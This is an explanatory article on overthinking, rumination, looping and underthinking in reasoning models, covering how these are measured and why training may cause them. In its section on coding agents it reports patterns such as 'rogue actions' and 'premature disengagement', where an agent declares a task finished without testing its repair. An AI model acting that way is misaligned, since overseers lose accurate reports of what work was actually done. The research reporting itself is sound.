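# Overthinking and looping in reasoning models, and how to monitor and interrupt their chains of thought

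## What are overthinking and looping?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought, and a recorded instance of it is a trace. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, but OpenAI did not release its traces. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January 2025 with traces that anyone could read. The extra writing helps a great deal on hard mathematics and programming, but overthinking and looping are two of the ways it can go wrong. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Looping is repeating the same ideas or exact words, sometimes until the model reaches its output limit.

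### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including its own output, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A sampling program uses these scores to pick one token and adds it to the text. The model cannot delete anything, so it can only correct a wrong line by writing more text, and the wrong line remains part of the input for every later step.

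The model generates both the chain of thought and the answer this way. In the template described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes its reasoning between an opening marker and a closing marker, then gives its answer. The model has to predict the closing marker like any other token, so it keeps reasoning until it samples that marker. A program outside the model can also insert the marker and prompt the model to answer, which researchers call early exit.

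Overthinking and looping make a model slower and more expensive to use. Each token takes a full pass through the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pass through the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Providers bill by the token. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and a trace ten times as long keeps the user waiting roughly ten times as long.

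How does the sampling program pick? It uses a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula, in which *u* is a token's score and *t* the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

Suppose a model has just written "The total is 3." and only three tokens are in the running: "So" with a score of 2, "Wait" with 1 and "Alternatively" with 0. The probabilities then come out like this:

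| Temperature | So | Wait | Alternatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program always takes the most likely token instead, which is called greedy decoding. If "Wait" were the most likely token, only slightly ahead of "So", greedy decoding would produce "Wait" at that point on every run, while sampling at temperature 1 would produce it on fewer than half.

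Reasoning models pick up the habit of writing "Wait" from training, in particular from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each question, checked the final answers by rule (comparing a number with the known result, or running code against test cases), and made responses that scored above their group's average more probable. The reward covered correctness and format, not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

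Smaller models usually learn to reason through distillation, in which developers train a small student model on text from a larger teacher model. The student learns the checking phrases along with the mathematics. Many experiments on overthinking and looping use distilled models because they take little compute to run and anyone can download them.

As a model computes the next token, it produces long vectors of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from those vectors. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell looping text from ordinary reasoning, and in two models the probes were right more than 99% of the time. Loops are an easy target because they are also visible in the text. It is more useful to detect whether the model's current answer is correct, and a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues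 (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites studies in which simple probes do this too. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

### Going on after the answer

One toy problem will do for all the failures. A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes; when does it arrive? The right answer is 11:05, and the traces below are invented. The mildest failure is to keep going when the answer is already there:

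> 9:40 plus 85 minutes is 11:05. Let me count back: 11:05 minus 85 minutes is 9:40. Good. In minutes past midnight, 580 plus 85 is 665, which is 11:05. On a 24-hour clock it is also 11:05.

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first comprehensive study of overthinking in reasoning models, gives the response of an open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, when asked what 2 plus 3 is. The response contains 13 solutions. The first is complete after 39 tokens, but the response continues to 901 tokens and includes solutions using binary and Roman numerals.

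That wastes money but leaves the answer intact. A worse outcome is harmful overthinking, in which a wrong final answer replaces a correct intermediate one:

> 9:40 plus 85 minutes is 11:05. Wait, 85 minutes is 1.25 hours, so an hour and a quarter. 9:40 plus 1:15 is 10:55. The answer is 10:55.

(Eighty-five minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, which the model misreads as 1.25 hours in the trace.) In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a test. They cut a finished trace after each step, append the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and make the model answer immediately. The earliest cut that yields the correct answer is the first correct step, and everything after it counts as overthinking. The overthinking is verbose if the full trace still ends in the correct answer, and harmful if it ends in a wrong one. The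 first correct step can be step zero, when the model answers correctly with no reasoning.

Under this definition, finding the first correct step requires knowing the true answer, so the test can be applied to benchmark results afterwards but can't be used to decide when a live system should stop. A forced answer can also be right by luck, especially on a multiple-choice question. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a lucky guess in any individual case.

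Other researchers define overthinking more loosely. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from length and treats thinking tokens that bring little or no gain as overthinking. Length is easy to measure, but a token count alone doesn't show how much reasoning a problem needed, because hard problems and overthinking can both produce long traces.

Rumination is a return to an approach or option that the trace has already examined, without anything new to add:

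> So 11:05. But could the 85 minutes leave out a stop on the way? The problem mentions no stop. 11:05. Let me redo the sum: 11:05. Hold on, what if there is a stop that the 85 minutes leave out? The problem doesn't mention one. 11:05.

Marjanović and colleagues took the word "rumination" from cattle chewing the cud. One of their DeepSeek-R1 traces counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them insist on sitting together. The trace reaches 720, which is correct, then fixes one person's seat and gets 240. It returns to 240 in the thirteenth round of reconsideration, with another attempt to work out which figure is right, and by the twentieth it has also produced 480. Rumination and harmful overthinking can occur in the same trace, but they are separate properties, because a trace can revisit the same doubt five times and still end on the right answer.

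### Loops

In rumination other work comes between the visits. When a whole stretch of text does nothing except restate the same ideas in different words, it is a semantic loop:

> I need the arrival time, so I add the journey to the departure. The arrival is the departure plus the duration. To know when the train gets in, I take when it left and add how long it ran. So what I want is the departure time with the journey added on.

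The trace never does the addition. A verbatim loop is cruder, since the words themselves recur:

> Add 85 minutes to 9:40. Wait, add 85 minutes to 9:40. Wait, add 85 minutes to 9:40. Wait, add 85 minutes to

and so on to the token limit, which in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 32,768 tokens and later 65,536.

A program can detect a verbatim loop by counting repeated text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, mark a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. That rule misses semantic loops, which often come earlier. In one trace from Pipis and colleagues, a small distilled model had to pair twelve letters into two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. The model counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived, in varying words, that each word is a sorted pair, and finally got stuck repeating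 one sentence that said so. Duan and colleagues found the same order when they grouped sentences by their hidden states. The trace was already returning to the same few groups while its wording still varied. They also describe numerical loops, in which digits recur in cycles during long calculations.

Language models repeated themselves in this way before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of comparable human text. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 reduced the rate to 0.66%. They also observed that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, which kept the loop going. They argued that human text is less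 repetitive because people avoid stating the obvious, and so don't write the most predictable next word for long, while greedy decoding always chooses it.

Pipis and colleagues recount that researchers linked repetition in models' output to repetition in the training text, and that looping became less severe as models grew and as developers trained them on better examples of instructions and responses. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, so most providers recommend running them at a temperature well above zero. In tests by Duan and colleagues, numerical loops occurred in models of every kind, but loops of whole sentences were far more common in reasoning models than in other models.

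### Stopping too soon, and the argument over checking

The opposite error is underthinking: stopping, or abandoning a promising line, before working it out.

> Add 60 minutes first: 10:40. Alternatively, convert everything to minutes past midnight. Alternatively, draw a timeline. Or maybe work backwards from noon. I'll say 11:00.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "underthinking" for reasoning models, shows a model trying 25 separate approaches to a problem about two ellipses. The first approach took 411 tokens and would have led to the answer if the model had continued with it. Instead, the model dropped it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens, and ended on a guess. The paper's underthinking score is the share of a wrong response that comes after the first sound approach, here 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong response with no sound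 approach scores zero, because in that case the model couldn't do the problem. Two other reasoning models judged which approaches were sound. They were right about 82% of the time in a check, so individual scores deserve some caution.

An underthinking trace can therefore be very long and look much like an overthinking one. In harmful overthinking, the correct answer was already available before the trace moved on, whereas in underthinking the trace had only a line of work that would have led to it. Fixing either error can cause the other, which is why *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores models on both. Llama-3.3-70B, which does no separate thinking, got 92.8% on the overthinking half and 8.8% on the underthinking half, for a combined score of 16.1.

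The line between checking and overthinking is disputed because a second look sometimes finds a real mistake. DeepSeek-AI published a trace in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and restarts the derivation, and they presented this as a gain from training. Chen and colleagues found that the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct one. In the rest, the right answer came only on a later attempt, so stopping at the first answer would have lost it.

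Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that solving a problem in several ways has value of its own. They respond by counting a later solution as useful only if its strategy is new. In the 2 plus 3 response, the fourth solution repeats the third and the fifth repeats the second, so neither counts as useful. The criterion is a little harsh, though, because redoing a sum by the same method can catch a mistake.

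Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge that moderate rumination may be a useful check. Some of the studies that Hu and colleagues survey find that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing, while others find it superficial. One finds that reflection during a response rarely changes the final answer, but that training on traces containing reflection improves a model's first attempt.

Part of the disagreement comes from hindsight. Caldarella and colleagues judge a trace with the correct answer already known, so their definition counts a check that finds no error as verbose overthinking. But when the model wrote the check, the answer might have been wrong. Whether such checks are worth their tokens depends on how often they correct a wrong answer and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, which can't be measured from a single trace.

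## How much reasoning comes after the answer, and does it do harm?

Researchers need many traces to judge whether a check was worth its tokens. As in the test by Caldarella and colleagues, they force trial answers partway through finished traces and compare them with the model's final answer or with the answer key. In one such test of five open models, between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the model's final answer was first available. In another, two models gave the right answer partway through but a wrong final answer on between a fifth and a third of the problems. Both results depend on what counts as reaching an answer.

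### Three measures on one trace

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) let the model finish, split its reasoning trace into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters, and collect a trial answer after each step. They then find the earliest step whose trial answer matches the model's final answer, and count every token after that step as surplus, whether or not the final answer is right.

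Other researchers measure from the correct answer, which takes an answer key. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, find the step where the correct answer first appears and divide its position by the total number of steps. If the answer appears in step 6 of 10, this "ratio of the first correct step" is 0.6. If the trace ends with the step that gets the answer, the ratio is 1. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, report the remainder instead:

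$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of steps in the trace, and *k*\* is the smallest number of opening steps after which the model gets the problem right when forced to answer. Only traces that end correctly are scored.

A judge model can also mark redundant steps directly, without trial answers. Min and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a question and two consecutive steps of a trace, and asked whether the second step added anything. They told it to mark the second step as redundant if it mainly restated, rephrased, verified or looped over the first. They used these labels to train a small detector, not to estimate how common redundancy is.

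The train problem from earlier, where the right answer is 11:05, shows how much the measures can differ. The trace, its trial answers and the judge's verdicts are invented.

| Step | Text | Trial answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. | 10:55 | new |
| 2 | 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. | 11:05 | new |
| 3 | 9:40 plus 1:25 is 11:05. | 11:05 | new |
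| 4 | Check: 11:05 minus 1:25 is 9:40. | 11:05 | redundant |
| 5 | Wait, 85 minutes is 1.25 hours, an hour and a quarter. | 10:55 | new |
| 6 | 9:40 plus 1:15 is 10:55. | 10:55 | new |

The final answer is 10:55. Five of the six steps are surplus if we count from the first time the trace reaches that answer, because a hasty guess after step 1 happened to match it. Counting from the correct answer instead gives four surplus steps, and the overthinking is harmful. The judge marks only one step, a valid check, and passes the two steps that make the answer wrong. Zhai and colleagues would exclude the trace.

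When a trace ends correctly, the first trial answer that matches the final answer is also the first correct one. If researchers collect trial answers in the same way for both measures, the measures therefore differ only on traces that end with a wrong answer.

### How large the surplus is

In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model reaches the correct answer after 500 tokens and then writes 452 more. Those extra tokens make up 47% of the trace, so nearly half of the cost and waiting time comes after the answer. The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, describes the extra tokens as cross-checks and reformulations.

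They then computed their ratio on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three models: a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, a version of it with further training, and Qwen3-8B. More than half of each model's correct responses continued past the first correct step. Neither the further training nor the stronger model substantially reduced this share. However, the ratio counts responses, so one with a single unnecessary sentence at the end counts the same as one twice as long as necessary.

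The 41–52% figure from Min and colleagues is a share of tokens. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a small Nemotron model from Nvidia, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The problems came from MATH-500, two years of the AIME, OlympiadBench (olympiad-level mathematics and science) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). The Qwen3 model was the most accurate of the five, but it spent more than half its tokens after first reaching its final answer.

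Zhai and colleagues report much higher figures. They took 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, and sampled three traces per problem from each of four models. Their results include only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended correctly. They also repeated the test by having GPT-4o-mini, a model without separate reasoning, read the same opening steps and give the answer instead of the original model.

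| Model | Benchmark | Redundant steps, own answer | Redundant steps, GPT-4o-mini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 90.6% | 33.5% |
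| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The figures are approximate. A check in the appendix gives about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, where the main result is 69.0%.

In six of the eight rows, the median trace needed only its first step. The steps after that are sometimes extremely wasteful. One problem asks for *a* + *b* when the domain of log *x*² is *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*. DeepSeek-R1's first step establishes that *x* can be anything except zero, so *a* and *b* are both 0. The trace then continues for another 85 steps, including a discussion of whether "log" means the natural logarithm.

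But in another of their examples, a seating problem with 141 steps, the first step only sets up the count and doesn't contain the answer. A forced answer after that step was still correct, so the set-up was enough to get the number. In cases like this, *ρ* measures how well a model can do the problem with hardly any written reasoning, not how long it continued after solving it.

The GPT-4o-mini column also supports this. When GPT-4o-mini reads Qwen3's MATH-500 traces in place of Qwen3 itself, the measured redundancy falls from 91% to 31%. Zhai and colleagues think Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from its own style of trace, but it may just be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and need less help from the trace. Either way, most of the 91% reflects which model reads the trace rather than what the trace contains.

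Redundancy fell as problems got harder for DeepSeek-R1, from 71.5% on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels to 58.9% on the hardest, and for its distilled version, from 73.1% to 46.1%. It stayed above 80% for QwQ and Qwen3. Some traces had no redundant steps. In one base-conversion problem, DeepSeek-R1 needed all 45 of its steps.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from the middle of traces. On MATH-500, only 0.9% of 8,507 such deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because later steps often repeat the deleted step's result and the end of the trace usually states the answer.

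A more practical way to measure the surplus reasoning is to remove some of it and see whether accuracy holds. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on traces from 600 problems to estimate from a model's hidden states how much reasoning remained. They treat the remaining length as a measure of the current step's difficulty. When the estimate is low, their program makes words that start another round of reflection less likely. On six mathematics benchmarks, this cut R1-Distill-7B's token use by 16% to 39% without lowering accuracy on any of them.

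Length is a doubtful measure of difficulty, an objection Caldarella and colleagues also raise, but the savings are real regardless of what the probe detects. On MATH-500 the saving was 19%. Min and colleagues' stopping method saved an average of 26% across their five models, again without losing accuracy. In practice, savings have so far been at most about half of the surplus identified in hindsight.

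### When a right answer turns wrong

Extra tokens cost money, but losing a correct answer is worse. Caldarella and colleagues define the minimum reasoning budget as the number of steps a model takes to first reach the correct answer. This number depends on both the model and the question, so the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Any reasoning after the first correct answer doesn't change it.

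Their harm rate *H* is the share of all questions for which some trial answer was correct and the final answer was wrong. They also report the accuracy of an ideal stop, which ends every trace at its first correct step. The two are tied together. Every trace that ends correctly has at least one correct trial answer, so the ideal stop keeps all of those and adds the ones that went wrong later:

$$\text{accuracy at the ideal stop} = \text{ordinary accuracy} + H$$

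The large gain from ideal stopping and the high harm rate are therefore one finding, expressed in two ways. For two language models working on text alone, the results were:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full trace | Right, then wrong (*H*) | Accuracy at ideal stop | Average steps, full trace | Average steps, ideal stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
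| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

Reasoning helps a great deal in every row. Qwen3 more than doubles its AIME score by thinking. But it still gets 41.7% of the AIME problems wrong, and in four-fifths of those cases a correct trial answer had appeared earlier in the reasoning.

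Luck could account for part of the GPQA figures, because a trace with 125 steps has 125 chances to reach the right answer, and a model that keeps switching between four options will eventually reach it. Luck is a poor explanation for the AIME results, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the harm rate is even higher. However, a correct number in an AIME trace could still be one of several candidates under consideration. The AIME is also small, with 30 problems a year.

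Caldarella and colleagues mostly studied five models that reason about images, using six benchmarks of diagrams, charts and visual mathematics. Harm rates, the share of questions a model had right and then got wrong, ran from 3.9% to 23.3% and averaged about 10%. (The abstract gives the largest gain from ideal stopping as 21%, but the text gives 23.3 points.) The harm clearly exceeded the net benefit on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, where harm rates were 3.9% to 7.8% and reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points over answering at once.

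Across these image benchmarks, the harm rate was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-answer questions. Caldarella and colleagues base their reply about lucky guesses on this gap, and suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model checking candidates, while an open question lets it wander. Luck is another reason to expect the gap, since a trace that drifts away from the right answer has a fair chance of landing back on it when there are only four options, but almost none when the answer can be anything. The free-answer questions may also have been harder, because the comparison pools different benchmarks.

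To identify what goes wrong in the extra reasoning, a judge model compared the last correct point with the final answer in 4,842 harmful traces. Most errors were misreadings of the image or failures of logic, and arithmetic was never the leading cause for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, the model was asked what would decrease in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill, but then kept reasoning and switched to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.

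The chance that an answer remains correct also falls as a trace goes on. About 100 steps after the first correct trial answer, only around 20% of trial answers were still right. But that figure leaves out traces that settled on the right answer and stopped before then. It therefore describes the most problematic traces and overstates how quickly a correct answer usually turns wrong.

DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose between quick and slow thinking, wrote about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker (11.2 against 23.4), but its harm rate was only slightly lower (8.6% against 11.1%).

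### Are longer traces more often wrong?

When researchers pool all the traces from a benchmark, the longer ones tend to be less accurate. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44.4% in the longest. Its distilled version fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. The drops were smaller for QwQ, from 93.3% to 73.3%, and Qwen3, from 100% to 84.4%.

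None of this shows that length causes errors. Hard problems take more steps and also produce more mistakes, so the longest group will be full of hard problems even if every one of those steps was useful. A token limit makes it worse. Zhai and colleagues say that they capped traces at 8,192 tokens, and a trace that hits the cap is among the longest and may never reach an answer. Their distilled model was right about 71% of the time overall, while Min and colleagues measured the same model at 90% on the full benchmark, so the cap may well explain part of the drop. (It can't have applied everywhere, since Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words.)

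A fair comparison of long and short responses holds the problem fixed. Huang and colleagues cite two studies that do this by sampling the same model several times on each problem. Shrivastava and colleagues looked at AIME 2025 problems that had drawn both right and wrong answers, and found that the longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of them. Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest of QwQ-32B's responses was 2 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one and used 31% fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues also cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, with about the same accuracy. This result is less useful here because the two models differ in much more than response length.

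Even on a fixed problem, a long trace can be the result of an error rather than its cause. A model that makes a mistake early may reason for longer because its checks keep failing, and cutting the trace short would then only produce the wrong answer sooner.

Huang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 problems from MATH-500, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response. Ordinary sampling gave 84% accuracy, with responses averaging 3,419 tokens. They then used a search program that extended four candidate traces at once and kept those with the highest average probability under the model, measured over the whole text. Accuracy rose to 92% and average length fell to 2,609 tokens. When the program ranked candidates only by the probability of their newest token, average length fell further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 79%. The method with the shortest responses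 was therefore the least accurate, and the improvement came from choosing better traces, which also happened to be shorter.

The trial-answer test by Caldarella and colleagues gives the strongest evidence of harm, because it holds the trace fixed and changes only where it ends. It shows that a correct answer was available earlier and that the later steps led away from it. We can't infer from this what a general policy of stopping sooner would do, because the researchers used the answer key to choose each stopping point.

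### Could the model have stopped there?

The hindsight problem applies to the trace with 452 tokens after the answer. At token 500, nothing in the text showed that the candidate answer was correct, so stopping there would have been risky. The risk depends on how often the model's first candidates are wrong.

Even when a model seems to have settled on an answer, that answer is often wrong. Min and colleagues looked for the first point in each trace where three trial answers in a row agreed. Averaged over their models and benchmarks, that answer was wrong 64% of the time, and in 55% of those cases the full trace reached the right one. Zhai and colleagues tested a cruder rule on DeepSeek-R1, ending the trace as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number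 before the last calculation.

Measuring from the final answer requires no answer key, but it can't be done while the model is still thinking because it requires the end of the trace. Of the three measures, only the judge's can be used during reasoning, and it can't distinguish useful checks from ones that aren't.

Some of the surplus was avoidable. Tu and colleagues and Min and colleagues cut tokens without an answer key, and Huang and colleagues found shorter and better traces using only the model's own probabilities. In many of these tests, at least a fifth to a third of the tokens were avoidable with present methods, and better methods might avoid more. These percentages come from open models released up to 2025, whose traces researchers can cut and restart, so we can't assume they hold for the larger models of 2026.

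### Agents that plan instead of acting

An agent is a model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and reading the results. Overthinking has another meaning for agents because they can get feedback by acting, for example by running a failing test, whereas a model doing a sum has only its own reasoning. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking in agents as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

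They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and collected 4,018 runs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the runs. It scored each one, without being told whether the repair had worked, from 0 (the agent acts and waits for results) to 10 (it ignores the environment entirely). Four experts scored 20 runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

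The judge looked for three patterns. In "analysis paralysis" the agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them. In "rogue actions" it issues a chain of dependent commands at once, without checking whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement" it declares the task finished, or gives up, based on its own prediction of the result.

Runs with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer issues, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models. The Decoder's *Language models can overthink and get stuck in endless thought loops* also reports that smaller models were more prone to overthinking, and models with built-in support for calling tools were less prone. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 showed no increase in overthinking, which the researchers attributed to its lack of reinforcement learning on software tasks.

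The score doesn't measure length, and only analysis paralysis resembles the overthinking in the mathematics studies. An agent that quits without testing its repair may have thought too little. The score is also linked to failure partly by definition, since quitting early and ignoring error messages are ways of failing at the task. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could assess that model only by its actions.

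More reasoning helped o1. It resolved 29.1% of the issues at its high-effort setting, for $1,400, and 21.0% of the same issues at its low-effort setting, for $400. The general warning against long thinking therefore doesn't apply here, although resolving the extra issues was expensive.

The best evidence that the overthinking score measures something real comes from using it to select runs. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort on each issue and kept the run with the lower score. This resolved 27.3% of the issues for $800, whereas choosing between the two runs at random would have resolved about 21%. Differences in difficulty between issues can't explain the gain, because the selection was between runs on the same issue. With three runs the rate was 30.3%, slightly above that of the high-effort setting and still cheaper.

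## Why do models go on thinking, and can training prevent it?

Developers usually reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer and don't penalize extra tokens, so training gives it little incentive to stop early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model writes short traces for some questions and very long ones for others. Experiments show that traces get longer when the model's immediate guess conflicts with its reasoning, and much longer when the question has no answer. Better training can remove much of the excess length. On one widely used 7-billion-parameter model, five methods cut tokens by roughly 30% to 50%, but four of them also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by two to four points.

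### When extra steps are free

Zhai and colleagues argue that overthinking follows from the reward itself. They model a trace as a series of moves on a problem that takes *K* successful advances to solve. At each step the model can try to advance, which works with probability *p*. It can also idle (restate, double-check, reflect) or stop. The reward is 1 if the model has made *K* advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

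$$J = P(\text{at least } K \text{ advances}) - \lambda\, E[T]$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *λ* is a price per step. In ordinary training *λ* is zero. Their theorem states that in this case no policy (a rule for choosing moves) with a finite average length is the best one. To prove it, they take a policy that sometimes stops too soon and replace those stops with further attempts. The new policy succeeds more often, and the added steps cost nothing.

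The theorem assumes, without saying so, that the model can't tell whether it has finished, so that another attempt always has some chance of helping. A model that could tell when it had made *K* advances could stop at that point. It would earn the full reward every time, after *K*/*p* steps on average, so a policy of finite length would be as good as any other. When steps carry no penalty, then, a model that is in doubt gains by taking more of them. Once it is sure, it earns the same reward whether it stops or goes over the answer ten more times.

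In the model, extra steps also never undo progress. But Caldarella and colleagues found that real traces can lose correct answers, and where that happens, rewarding only correctness already creates some incentive to stop. The token limit creates another, because a trace that reaches it without an answer earns no reward.

The theorem would explain why all four models that Zhai and colleagues tested produced so many redundant steps. But as far as the researchers know, none of the four was trained with a length penalty, so the study has no such model for comparison and can't show that the reward is responsible. The researchers extend the argument to distilled models, whose teachers were trained with the same kind of reward.

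They also suggest that the four models overthink for different reasons. The redundant share varied less between traces on the same problem in QwQ and Qwen3 (average standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04) than in DeepSeek-R1 (0.09) and its distilled version (0.11). They conclude that QwQ and Qwen3 write at length by default, while the other two do so when they have difficulty. This may be right, but a share already above 90% has little room to vary.

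### How a long wrong answer dilutes its penalty

One detail of the training arithmetic may lengthen wrong answers in particular. The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each response a score *A*, positive if it did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response. The standard version divides by the response's length |*y*|, so if we leave out a cap on the size of updates, the push on each token is

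$$\frac{A}{|y|}$$

With scores of 1 and −1, this gives:

| Response | Tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Right | 10,000 | +0.0001 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.0001 |

The marker that closes the reasoning is one of these tokens. Training lowers the probability of closing ten times as strongly after a short wrong answer as after a long one, and raises it ten times as strongly after a short right answer as after a long one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that dividing by length should therefore shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that a hard training set produces more wrong responses, so it pushes the model most strongly towards length until the model learns to solve most of the problems.

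The measured effect is small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on 100 GSM8K questions, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO training, while right answers stayed at 212. Only some of the 100 answers were wrong, so chance could explain the 14-token difference. *RL in Name Only?* found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained on right responses alone. This suggests that training on wrong responses increases length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

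*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the effects of correct and incorrect responses roughly cancel out. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that caps updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Its caps leave mostly correct responses to learn from, so the same division makes responses shorter.

The bias is easy to remove. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that an algorithm called DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. Another algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by response length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this increases variance, which makes updates noisier.

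Even if the effect is larger than these measurements suggest, it can't explain why a model solved 2 plus 3 thirteen times, because its answer was right and dividing by length favours shorter responses when the answer is right. Results from Huang and colleagues also count against the bias as a main cause. They gave four reasoning models more GRPO training, without a length penalty, and responses on MATH-500 became 8% to 21% shorter. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues wouldn't lead us to expect this either, although a token limit during training could also have shortened the responses.

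### A first guess that conflicts with the working

A model can usually guess an answer to a question without reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this guess continues to influence the model while it reasons. If the reasoning leads to a different answer, the model is more likely to write "Wait" and start checking. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 is asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". Its initial guess is 2, and after its reasoning correctly reaches 3, it continues checking.

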